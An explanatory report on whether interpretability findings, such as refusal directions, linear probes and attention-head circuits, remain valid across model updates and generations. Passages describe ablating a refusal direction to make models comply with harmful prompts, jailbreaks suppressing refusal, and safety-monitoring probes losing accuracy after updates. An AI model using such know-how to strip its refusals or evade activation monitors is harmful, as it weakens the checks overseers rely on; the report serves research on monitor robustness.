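# Whether interpretability results stay valid across successive frontier model generations

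## What interpretability results claim and what changes between models

Interpretability is the study of what a trained AI model computes internally, rather than what it outputs. Researchers record a network's intermediate numbers, look for structure in them, and change them to see whether the model's behaviour changes. Most of this work examines one trained model at a time, and developers replace their models quickly. In August 2024, *Gemma Scope* (2024) released a large set of public tools for studying the internals of Gemma 2, a family of language models from Google DeepMind whose weights anyone can download. Gemma 3 followed in March 2025, and a technical report on Gemma 4 was available by July 2026. Applying what others learned with Gemma Scope to Gemma 4 is a problem because every number in those tools came from Gemma 2.

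Whether an interpretability result from an older model is still useful for a newer one depends on the exact claim and on how much of the older model remains in the newer one.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A tokeniser cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is typically a few thousand entries long. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to the vector they receive. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field from November 2026, give the rule for layer ℓ, which in simplified form is:

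h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Its value at one layer and one token is an activation, and the number of entries in that activation is the model's width.

A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's state, that the activations represent. A feature often corresponds to a direction in activation space, and the further an activation extends in that direction, the more strongly the property is present. This holds for many features but not all, and Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation. A circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out an identifiable computation. In the best-known example, two attention heads together continue a repeated sequence. If "A B" appeared earlier in the text, the model predicts "B" after the next "A".

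Interpretability research often uses three tools. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on activations to detect one property. It shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of features, which sometimes has millions of entries. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to activations to change behaviour. These tools are instruments, meaning that they are fitted to one model's internals. A finding is a claim about how the model represents or computes something, and is separate from the instrument that supported it.

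### Four kinds of claim

Refusal is a good example because many teams have studied it. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) computed a single direction for each chat model by taking the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Removing this direction from the activations sharply lowered the refusal rate, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. The team concluded that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal in the models they tested.

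A reader can take four different claims from this experiment. The narrowest is an instrument claim, that this vector changes how often this model refuses. A role claim adds that the model's own refusals depend on the vector's direction. An algorithm claim describes how the model gets from prompt to refusal, such as earlier layers detecting harm and recording it along one direction, and later layers turning that record into a refusal. The experiment is consistent with such an account but doesn't establish it. A general claim extends any of these to untested chat models.

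The instrument claim can fail on its own, or almost on its own. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) built refusal vectors for three related models: the Llama-3.1-8B base model, which has only learned to continue text; a version fine-tuned on the public Tülu 3 conversations; and the developer's instruct model, which had gone through full post-training, the later stages that turn a base model into an assistant. They then tested all three vectors on the instruct model with 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts, and counted the answers that opened with a stock refusal phrase.

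| Source of the vector | Refusals of harmless prompts, vector added | Refusals of harmful prompts, direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0% | 98% |
| Instruct model itself | 100% | 1% |
| Tülu 3 fine-tune | 98% | 36% |
| Base model | 8% | 95% |

The base model's refusal vector is nearly useless on its successor, although adding it to the base model itself raised refusals of harmless prompts from 1% to 59%. Both models therefore have a direction that can induce refusal. There is less support for the stricter claim that the base model relies on this direction to refuse, because removing it barely changed the model's already rare refusals of harmful prompts, from 21% to 17%. A probe for true and false statements carried over much better after the same update. When trained on the base model, it came within four percentage points of the instruct model's own probe on all six test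 datasets.

In other cases the instrument detects the behavior but the role claim fails. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) examined why models that refuse a harmful request in conversation may still carry it out when they have software tools to call. Removing the refusal direction lowered refusal in Command-R and, more weakly, in Mistral and Llama. It raised refusal in Qwen and Gemma, the opposite of what we would expect if the direction caused refusal. Yet weak activation along the direction predicted unsafe tool calls fairly well in every model, with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.86. (AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guesswork.)

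Those results also weaken the general claim. Adding the refusal direction made Qwen and Llama refuse benign prompts but had no effect in Mistral or Gemma. Of the four families with both tests, only Llama behaved as expected from the 2024 study. Some of the disagreement may come from differences in method, since Barez and colleagues note that how refusal directions are constructed varies with the model and the experimental setting.

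The claim that a single direction controls refusal has also held up poorly, though steering still works. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal and found them geometrically distinct. Safety refusals grouped together, apart from refusals made because the model lacked an ability or the request was unclear. Steering along the different directions still produced much the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing, which the study attributes to a shared core of features. Successful steering is therefore little evidence that the single-direction description is correct.

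Algorithm claims are the most likely to fail, because each step they describe could be false. According to the literature review in *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, at different token positions. A jailbreak, a prompt written to get past a model's safeguards, can suppress the refusal while the representation of harm remains. An account in which a single direction both represents harm and produces refusal cannot explain this. New kinds of training can also add steps. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that in one such model, trained to imitate a larger one, the first sentence of the chain of thought largely determined whether the model refused. Refusal in that model depends partly on words it has already written,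 and a study of activations on the prompt alone would miss that part of the process.

General claims also face a sampling problem. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, defines a model instance by its architecture, initial parameters and training data, and asks what researchers can conclude about other instances from a finding about one. Trott notes that the field has no clear principles for drawing a representative sample of language models. Researchers study the models they can get, and the way those models are trained varies. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training method that deliberately gives a model several refusal directions. In the three models tested, between four and six of the directions could each induce strong refusal alone. If a developer adopted such a method, the single-direction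 claim would be false for the next release, even if it had been true for the last one.

### What each kind of update preserves

An update is any change that replaces one set of weights with another. Updates differ enormously in how much they leave unchanged, and they can be roughly ranked by it.

| Update | Layer numbering | Width | Tokeniser | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical compression | same | same | same | nearly the same |
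| Fine-tuning | same | same | same | inherited, then shifted |
| Further post-training stage | same | same | usually the same; prompt format may change | inherited, then shifted |
| Version increment, same architecture | same | same | usually the same | inherited if training continued from the old weights |
| New pretraining run or architecture | often different | often different | often different | unrelated |

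The last column needs explaining. Barez and colleagues point out that no operation in the residual stream singles out particular axes. One could therefore rotate the whole space and adjust the weights to match without changing what the network computes. So the direction that represents refusal depends partly on chance in the training run. Trott observes that the order of attention heads within a layer is also arbitrary. A new model keeps these arbitrary features if it starts from its predecessor's weights, but training from fresh random weights produces new ones.

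Compression, usually quantisation, stores the same weights in fewer bits so that the model costs less to run. Fine-tuning trains the weights further on a narrower body of data, often through a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of extra weights beside the original ones. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) studies both and defines an update as a change that keeps the architecture and the tokeniser interface. "Layer 12" therefore means the same place before and after an update, and an old probe can run on the new activations without modification, though its readings may no longer be right.

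A further post-training stage can change the format of a model's input as well as its weights. The OLMo 2 models, for example, go from a base model through supervised fine-tuning and preference training to a final instruct version. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tracked probes through these stages. Between the base model and supervised fine-tuning, they had to switch from raw text to a chat template, the fixed markup around each turn of a conversation, so they could not separate the effect of the new format from that of the new weights.

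Version numbers are a poor guide to how much a model has changed. Between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, the developer changed how token positions are encoded and raised the maximum input from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens. Version 0.2 of Mistral-7B-Instruct removed the 4,096-token limit on the attention window, and version 0.3 enlarged the vocabulary from 32,000 to 32,768 entries. Shire and Kim list all of these as updates between models of identical width. A developer could train a model of the same shape from scratch, so equal width does not prove common descent. But in the five version increments among their main test pairs, the old probes ranked prompts almost as well on the new model as on the old, which would be hard to explain if the two models' coordinates were unrelated.

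When models differ most, a tool built for the old one often cannot run on the new one at all. The Gemma Team's report *Gemma 2* (2024) gives widths of 2,304, 3,584 and 4,608 for its three sizes of model. A linear probe for the middle one is a list of 3,584 weights, one for each entry of the activation, and it has no defined output on a vector of any other length. Shire and Kim left the step from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 out of their study for this reason. The two generations also differ in other ways. Gemma 2 alternates between local layers, which attend to nearby text, and global layers, which attend to all of it. The Gemma Team's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes five local layers for every global one, a different method of keeping attention scores in bounds, a tokeniser with 262,000 entries, and training on images. The two generations have only one size in common, 27 billion parameters,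 so for the other sizes it is not obvious which new model corresponds to which old one.

*Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model in which only 3.8 billion of 26 billion parameters are active at a time. A circuit that includes a particular MLP in Gemma 2 has no single obvious counterpart in this model. The finding might still hold for Gemma 4 in some form, but to check, a researcher would have to build new tools and decide what counts as the same mechanism.

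### A finding can outlast its instrument, and the reverse

If an interpretability tool built for an older model fails on a newer one, that is weak evidence against the finding it supported. Duan trained probes on two models to detect properties such as harmful requests and private information, then applied the same probes after various updates to the models. Where a probe lost accuracy after fine-tuning, training a new one on the updated activations recovered most of the loss. The updated activations still encoded the distinction, but along a direction the old probe no longer matched.

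An interpretability tool can also keep working after a model loses the behavior people relied on. Shire and Kim cite a study of compressed models in which a probe for harmful input could keep its AUROC, but this did not guarantee that the compressed model still refused. The probe detects harm in the prompt, while refusal depends on what later layers do with that information, so a team that checked only the probe would miss a loss of refusal.

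Barez and colleagues warn more generally that a mechanistic explanation validated at one checkpoint, a saved state of the weights during training, "may not apply to other checkpoints of the same model". They give two reasons. First, the directions that represent features drift as training continues, which makes probes and sparse autoencoders unreliable even when the features persist. Second, the components that carry out a computation can change while the capability stays the same. A claim about the original components then becomes false, and this can't be detected from the model's behaviour.

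The warning concerns checkpoints within a single training run, where width, tokeniser and starting weights are all constant. Less is guaranteed to stay the same between model generations. The warning is about what researchers have yet to test and is not a prediction that explanations will fail. The same survey reports that representations, once formed, are largely consistent between training runs that differ only in their random starting point. It recommends re-testing an explanation on neighbouring checkpoints and other random seeds to learn how far it extends.

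## What it means for two models to share a mechanism

To re-test an explanation on a second model, a researcher needs a standard for deciding whether the two models share a mechanism. Two models can give the same answers by different computations, so matching behaviour is not enough. Requiring the components to match exactly would be too strict, because training a model afresh produces different weights throughout. Trott proposes five respects in which mechanisms in different models can correspond.

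### Five axes of correspondence

A previous-token head, or 1-back head, is an attention head that attends from each token mainly to the one before it. In the repeated-sequence circuit from the previous section, it records at "B" that the preceding token was "A", and an induction head in a later layer uses that record to predict "B" after the next "A". Previous-token heads in two models could correspond along any of these axes:

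| Axis | What has to match | Example claim about the previous-token head |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | What the component does | Both models have a head that passes on information about the preceding token |
| Developmental | When in training it appears | It appears after about 2 billion tokens |
| Positional | Its layer, as a number or as a fraction of total depth | It sits about halfway up the stack |
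| Relational | How it connects to other components | An induction head in a later layer reads its output |
| Configurational | Its geometry in weight space or activation space | Its weights lie in the same region of weight space |

Trott thinks function is probably the only axis on which two circuits must match to count as the same. Trott's essay *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* (2025) restates the framework for a wider audience and suggests testing for a match by knocking out each circuit in its own model and checking whether the two models' behaviour changes in a similar way. The other axes add confidence and help researchers describe how two models differ. Induction heads in many models match in function, timing, relative position and relations to other heads, but Trott knew of no study of their configuration.

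Software now finds circuits automatically, but Trott argues that researchers who use it to analyse every new release from scratch would still need a vocabulary for comparing the results. This seems right, because two automated analyses produce two lists of components, and researchers can't tell from the lists alone whether the mechanism changed.

### Timing agrees better than location

Trott tried out two of the axes on Pythia, a family of public models with saved checkpoints from throughout training. The study covered four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and nine random seeds of each, so that models of the same size differed only by chance. At 16 checkpoints, Trott ran each model on ten English stories and scored every head by the average share of attention it gave to the preceding token. For a sentence of n tokens, where A(i, j) is the attention from token i to token j,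 the score is:

R = [A(2, 1) + A(3, 2) + ... + A(n, n−1)] / (n − 1)

Strong 1-back attention consistently appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, and a single curve fitted to all the models explained 95% of the variance. Trajectories correlated at 0.99 on average between models of the same size trained with different seeds, and at 0.95 between sizes. Larger models developed 1-back attention slightly earlier and reached a higher peak.

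Location was less consistent. In the smallest model, which has six layers, the 1-back heads tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Across sizes, the heads showed some sign of peaking in the middle layers, but their locations otherwise had little in common. The location results also changed when Trott used a different measure of 1-back attention, while the timing results did not. Trott recorded only where heads attend and ran no causal test, so the study does not examine the functional axis.

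The same pattern appears for a harder ability, using context to pick the right sense of an ambiguous word. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) found that performance improved along much the same path across seeds of the 14-million-parameter Pythia model, but the layer with the most important attention heads varied.

For *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-style models from scratch, using 50 seeds for each two-, four- or eight-layer design and five for each 12-layer design. They matched each attention head in one trained copy of a design to the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of another copy. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity of the best match was about 1.0 in layer 1 but only 0.70 in layer 5. Allowing matches from any layer raised the scores only slightly, so many middle-layer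 heads seem to have no close counterpart in any layer.

In the deeper layers, the unstable heads tended to be more important to the model than other heads in the same layer. Switching to an optimiser with a different form of weight decay, which limits the growth of the weights, made heads substantially more stable, and a developer could make such a change between generations for unrelated reasons. The largest of these models has only 124 million parameters, but instability grew with depth within the range tested, which is a reason to doubt claims about individual heads in much deeper models.

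### Why raw directions cannot be compared

Bali and colleagues could compare attention patterns directly because the rows and columns of a pattern correspond to the tokens of the prompt, which are the same for every model. Activations can't be compared this way because their entries are coordinates along axes that differ between models, partly by chance, as explained in the previous section.

A constructed example shows the problem. Take model A, with activation h, and a component that reads h through a weight matrix W. Now build model B by applying a rotation Q to everything that components write into the residual stream, and the reverse rotation, Qᵀ, wherever they read from it. The component in model B computes:

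(W Qᵀ)(Q h) = W h

The two models give identical outputs on every input and use the same algorithm. But a feature that lies along direction v in model A lies along Qv in model B. Researchers usually compare directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. If Q is a random rotation, the cosine between v and Qv averages zero, with a typical size of 1/√d for a model of width d. At a width of 3,584, as in the middle-sized Gemma 2 model, that is about 0.017. Two unrelated features would give the same result, so a cosine near zero says nothing about whether the models share the feature. (A high cosine would be surprising between independently trained models, and would suggest that one had inherited weights from the other.)

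A neuron's number in one model doesn't identify a counterpart in another either, because swapping any two hidden units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's function unchanged.

A low cosine can wrongly suggest that two models compute different things, even when they share most of their weights. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) compared low-rank adapters that differed only in their random seed. The weight changes from two seeds had a cosine of 0.026, but the resulting changes in prediction correlated at 0.93. Each adapter could change the weights only within a small, randomly chosen subspace, so the cosine would have been low whatever the adapters computed. The study concerns weights rather than activations.

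Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing quantities that don't depend on coordinates or by fitting a map from one model's activations to the other's, which a later section covers.

### A formal test of equivalence

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) combines such maps with a definition of when two explanations are the same. In their terms, an interpretation is a human-readable account of an algorithm, and an implementation is any model that the account correctly describes. Two interpretations are equivalent if every implementation of one is also an implementation of the other. This lets researchers ask whether two models share an algorithm without first identifying it.

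Nobody can list every implementation, so the procedure, called Congruity, samples them:

1. Make variants of models A and B by altering components outside each model's circuit for the task. These changes should leave the algorithm intact, so each variant is another implementation of it.
2. Take two variants of A and one of B. Measure how well a linear map can turn the first A variant's activations into the second's and back, then do the same between the first A variant and the B variant. The linear map absorbs any difference in coordinates.
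3. Score 1 if the two A variants are at least as close to each other as A is to B, and 0 otherwise. Repeat with A and B exchanged.

After n rounds with a total score of s, congruity is 1 − |s/n − 1|. If the models share an algorithm, each of the two comparisons in a round is roughly a coin flip, so s/n is about 1 and congruity is close to 1. If the algorithms differ, variants of the same model are always closer to each other than to variants of the other model, so s/n is 2 and congruity is 0.

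Sun and Toneva first tested this on models whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and built 100 transformers for each algorithm. Models with the same algorithm scored high. Average congruity was 0.43 among the four algorithms that sort the list, and 0.01 between these and the two that count duplicates. The score therefore seems to reflect degrees of similarity between algorithms.

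They then turned to trained language models and a task called indirect object identification. If a sentence introduces John and Mary and then has John hand something over, the model should name Mary as the recipient. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges et al., 2024) had followed circuits through training and found a consistent one for this task across Pythia sizes. Other researchers had found a different circuit shared by two sizes of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. Congruity scores were consistent with both findings, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, although two of the Pythia models scored unexpectedly high against a GPT-2 model. This evidence suggests that an analysis of this task in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model would also apply to the 2.8-billion-parameter one. The same may not hold between successive model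 generations, which often don't share training data and a basic design as the Pythia models do.

Intermediate scores are harder to interpret. When Sun and Toneva compared how GPT-2 ordinarily predicts the next token with how it identifies parts of speech, congruity was 0.48, slightly higher than among the sorting algorithms. Congruity rose for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, where they expected grammar to matter most, but they had no known answer to check the scores against.

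Their theory explains when similar activations are good evidence. Let E be the distance between two interpretations and D the distance between the models' activations after linear mapping. With the error terms abbreviated to e and e′, the bounds are:

(D − e) / (L + 1) ≤ E ≤ D + K + e′

L measures how sharply activations can change when the circuit changes a little, and K measures how much the implementations of a single interpretation can differ from one another. A large D means that the interpretations differ, unless L is also large. A small D guarantees that they are close only if K is small, and K is large for vague interpretations. For example, "detect harm, then refuse" would fit so many different circuits that similar activations would guarantee very little about a shared mechanism.

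Whether two models count as sharing a mechanism also depends on how detailed the description of the algorithm is, and the definition doesn't work unless that level of detail is fixed. The procedure detects only linear similarity, so it could miss a more complicated correspondence. The largest practical obstacle is that someone must already have found the circuit in both models to know which components are safe to alter.

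### When the circuits differ but the computation does not

Circuit discovery is less repeatable than the phrase "the circuit" implies. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu et al., 2026) studied a copying task in five Pythia models. Given "A B C D ... A B C", the model should predict "D". The team drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare words to common ones, plus a mixed control. They ran a standard algorithm that goes through the connections between components one at a time and removes each one unless doing so would noticeably change the output. Three runs for each condition and model produced 75 circuits.

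In the largest model, circuits from different bands had an average overlap of 0.37, measured as shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit. Circuits from the same band overlapped by only 0.39, so the low overlap between bands is weak evidence that the circuits were specialised. Connections found for just one band raised accuracy on the other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on their own band. Swapping internal activations between bands left the copying intact at least 94% of the time in all but the smallest model.

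A test that never finds differences would have given the same result, so Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to follow two rules, copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised answer. They confirmed by direct intervention that six of the models used different components for the two rules. In all six, the method detected the difference, and connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

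The study varied inputs within each model and didn't compare models. Three runs on the same band in the largest model shared only 21% to 27% of their connections, yet the circuits performed almost identically. A similar overlap between a fine-tuned model's circuit and its predecessor's is therefore no evidence that the mechanism changed. Researchers need to extract the old circuit several times to learn how much disagreement to expect from the method alone.

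Models with the same accuracy can have real structural differences. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports one training seed that matched the others' accuracy but had its specialised attention layer at layer 0 instead of layer 1. The study leaves open whether this is the same algorithm one layer earlier or a different algorithm. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) argues that a single model may also use several mechanisms for what researchers regard as one task. Its successor might then keep some of them and lose others, so there would be no single answer to whether the mechanism persists.

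### When the components match but the computation may not

Finding the same head in two models is not enough to show that they share a mechanism either, because a head keeps its layer and number after fine-tuning even if its work changes. According to Makou and colleagues, Franco and colleagues (2026) found that in the indirect-object task, heads that copy the correct name to the output keep that general role across differently worded prompts, but the internal signals they carry can be entirely different. If the signals can differ within one model, they could also differ between versions.

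A head or MLP may also appear in both models' circuits simply because it is useful for almost any task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks, from addition to science questions, in five models. They asked whether a task's circuit is consistent, meaning that the same parts recur across examples, and specific, meaning that removing it harms its own task more than others.

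| Parts of the circuit | Share of a typical example's circuit made of recurring parts | Extra accuracy lost from removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | 78–89% | 0.7–5.4 percentage points |
| Individual MLP neurons | 4–5% | 27–29 percentage points |

The ranges cover two methods of finding circuits. Circuits made of heads and MLPs were consistent but hardly specific, while circuits made of neurons were the reverse. Sparse autoencoder features, which Li and Subramani tried only in Gemma 2 2B, were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

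The choice of method affected circuit overlap more than the choice of task did. Two methods applied to the same task found head-and-MLP circuits with an overlap of 0.23, while one of those methods applied to two different tasks found circuits with an overlap of 0.56. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components were in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLPs. A team that used one method on two model generations could therefore find very similar circuits and learn mainly that both models have general-purpose MLPs.

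These results expose a weakness in the knockout test for functional correspondence. Suppose that removing a circuit from the old model ruins its ability to add, and removing a similar circuit from the new model does the same. If removing the circuit for an unrelated task would damage addition just as much, the match is almost no evidence of a shared mechanism. The test therefore has to include removing an unrelated circuit from each model for comparison.

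### Which correspondence each kind of claim needs

An instrument claim, such as "this vector changes how often the model refuses", depends on the configurational axis. The direction has to be in nearly the same place in activation space, at a layer where the intervention still works. Functional correspondence is not enough, because Du and colleagues' base-model refusal vector failed on the instruct model. An instrument claim will normally fail on a model trained from scratch unless someone fits a map between the two models' activation spaces.

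A claim about the role a direction or circuit plays carries over to a new model only if that model has a direction or circuit with the same function. Researchers have to establish this by intervening on the new model and comparing the effect with that of intervening on an unrelated direction or circuit. A claim about the role of the refusal direction, for example, can remain true even if the direction moves to other coordinates or another layer.

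An algorithm claim holds in a new model only if each step has the same function and the steps connect in the same way, which is the relational axis. For example, if the claim is that a representation of harm triggers refusal, researchers must find representations of both harm and refusal in the new model and show that changing the harm representation alters the refusal representation. Congruity could provide supporting evidence if the claim is detailed enough for a match to be informative.

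A claim that a mechanism is general needs functional correspondence across a varied sample of models. Position and timing can help predict which untested models have the mechanism and where to look for it, but the evidence so far comes mostly from small models trained for research. Trott notes that seeds and training checkpoints are not available for most other models. Outside researchers therefore usually can't check when a mechanism develops during training, which is where agreement in the Pythia study was strongest.

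## Whether circuits survive further training

Most circuit studies analyse a model once, at the end of pretraining, but developers often train it further. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges and colleagues followed circuits through the training of the Pythia models. Pythia's developers had saved 154 checkpoints of each model over 300 billion tokens of training, most of them about 2 billion tokens apart.

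### Heads change while the algorithm stays

The team chose four tasks that small models can learn: indirect object identification (the task with John and Mary), choosing a pronoun that fits a name, choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, and completing a phrase such as "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

They looked for circuits at the checkpoints of models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used an automated method to estimate how much each connection between components mattered to the task. They then searched for the smallest set of high-scoring connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when all other connections carried activations from a misleading prompt, such as one with the two names swapped.

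Once a model had learned a task, it rarely got much worse at it, but the heads doing the work changed. Indirect object identification shows this best because its algorithm is the best understood of the four. In the fully trained Pythia models it has three steps:

1. Induction heads and, in all but the 160-million-parameter model, duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has appeared before.
2. S-inhibition heads (the S stands for subject) use this signal to tell later heads which name to avoid.
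3. Name-mover heads therefore attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Copy-suppression heads make "John" less likely because it is repeated.

In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 in layer 4 began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens. At 30 billion tokens it suddenly stopped, and other heads took its place. A paper based on the 20-billion-token checkpoint could have correctly called this head a name mover, but the claim would have been false for the last nine-tenths of training.

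To check whether the algorithm had also changed, the team measured what share of each step's effect came from the expected types of head. They replaced a head's output with its output on an altered prompt, let the change reach the answer only through chosen later heads, and compared the effect with that of all heads that could influence the step. The expected types accounted for more than 70% of the effect in the last step and generally more than half in the other two. These shares stayed level after the circuit had formed, with no dramatic shift when individual heads changed roles, so the three-step account remained true even after a claim about a particular head had become false.

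The same kind of exchange happened in the task with years. Successor heads promote the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". The model's main successor head, in layer 5, lost this behaviour towards the end of training, while a head in layer 11 showed more of it.

The measure of stability counts name movers and copy-suppression heads together in the last step. The share could therefore stay the same even if the model came to rely less on copying the right name and more on suppressing the wrong one, which some readers would call a different algorithm. Tigges and colleagues also warn that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms and so may not show the same stability.

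### Fine-tuning can enlarge a circuit

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), Prakash, Shaham and colleagues tested whether a circuit found in a base model still works after fine-tuning. They used an entity-tracking task, in which a prompt describes the contents of seven boxes and the model must say what is in one of them. In Llama-7B, they found a circuit of 72 attention heads that on its own matched the full model's accuracy. They then tested the same 72 heads, without adjustment, in three fine-tuned versions of the model.

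| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy of the old circuit alone | Share of performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 0.66 | 0.66 | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B | user conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 97% |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, low-rank adapter | 0.82 | 0.73 | 89% |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 | 88% |

Random circuits of the same size scored about zero, so the result depends on which 72 heads are chosen. The old circuit did better in the two arithmetic models than in Llama-7B itself. The groups of heads also kept their roles. In all the models, they pass along the position of the queried box in the text, which later heads use to find the right object. When Prakash and colleagues moved activations from the fine-tuned models' circuits into Llama-7B, its performance improved, so the models' internal representations were still compatible.

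After the update, the original heads still tracked entities, but they no longer made up the complete circuit. When the team searched the arithmetic models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the original one. The test left every MLP in place, so a change inside the MLPs would not count as a change of circuit.

Prakash and colleagues cite a concurrent study by Jain and colleagues (2023), which found that fine-tuning small constructed transformers rarely alters the capabilities they acquired in pretraining. Both studies examined models that keep predicting text from left to right, and a more drastic adaptation preserved much less.

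### Converting a model to diffusion

An ordinary, autoregressive language model writes one token at a time, using only the text so far. A masked diffusion model starts with blanks and fills them in over several rounds, using the text on both sides. Developers can save computation by converting a trained autoregressive model into a diffusion model rather than training one from scratch. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) compared two autoregressive models with the diffusion models made from them, pairing Qwen2.5 with Dream and Llama 2 with DiffuLLaMA. All four models have 7 billion parameters.

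They used two tasks that a model can solve from the preceding text, indirect object identification and comparing years, and two that depend on the whole sequence. In Countdown, the model must write an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number, and in infilling, it must supply a missing phrase in the middle of a passage. For each model and task, they kept the 1,000 connections with the highest estimated importance. They then measured the overlap within each pair and the average layer of the important components, weighted by importance.

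| Task | Pair | Accuracy, before → after | Overlap of connections | Average layer, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Qwen → Dream | 96% → 90% | 0.193 | 17.5 → 20.4 |
| Indirect object | Llama → DiffuLLaMA | 97% → 88% | 0.088 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Later year | Qwen → Dream | 96% → 92% | 0.290 | 18.7 → 14.4 |
| Later year | Llama → DiffuLLaMA | 94% → 83% | 0.054 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
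| Countdown | Qwen → Dream | 24% → 48% | 0.008 | 16.5 → 4.8 |
| Countdown | Llama → DiffuLLaMA | 25% → 32% | 0.032 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Infilling | Qwen → Dream | 63% → 75% | 0.225 | 13.7 → 3.8 |
| Infilling | Llama → DiffuLLaMA | 64% → 70% | 0.018 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

The change in depth separates the two kinds of task well. Computation for Countdown and infilling moved into the first few layers in both model pairs, whether the team kept 50 connections or 1,000. The overlap scores separate them less clearly. Dream shares more of Qwen's connections for infilling than for indirect object identification, even though the infilling computation moved ten layers.

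An overlap of 0.193 is also hard to interpret on its own, because Makou and colleagues found that repeated searches in one unchanged model can agree almost as poorly. An intervention gave better evidence that the inherited connections still mattered for indirect object identification. Removing the connections shared by the two models cut accuracy on this task to 28.1%, while removing the same number of unshared connections left it at 92.4%.

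Even where the connections survived, the components' outputs changed. When Kong and colleagues translated these outputs into vocabulary, the most important heads in Qwen and Llama pointed strongly to people's names. In Dream, the leading components often pointed to other proper nouns, such as "Kremlin". This translation is only a rough diagnostic, but the difference is a reason not to treat surviving connections as proof that the algorithm survived.

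Accuracy fell slightly on the tasks whose circuits were better preserved and rose on the tasks whose circuits moved. But a jump in performance doesn't reliably show that a circuit has been rebuilt. The arithmetic fine-tunes of Llama-7B gained 16 percentage points in accuracy while still using the old circuit. The Countdown comparison covers only the fifth of the problems that both models in a pair solved. And because conversion changes the training objective, the data and the way the model generates text, the study can't show which of these changes moved the computation.

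### Heads that take up other work

An attention head that loses its role may acquire a new one. The best-studied case involves in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that induction heads play a major role in this ability in both small and large models. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output compactly represents the task.

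To find function-vector heads, the researchers gave a model ten examples with shuffled answers, which teach it nothing about the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on prompts with correct examples. If this helped the model answer correctly, the head must carry information about the task.

Yin and Steinhardt tracked induction heads and function-vector heads through eight checkpoints in each of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads, and their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose, but no head changed in the opposite direction.

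Unlike in the replacement of a name mover, the model's method may change here along with the heads. In 12 trained models, removing function-vector heads did the most damage to learning from examples. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads that were not also strong function-vector heads did about as little damage as removing random heads. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, removing either kind had similar effects, so a researcher who studied only that model would have overestimated the importance of induction heads in larger models of the same family.

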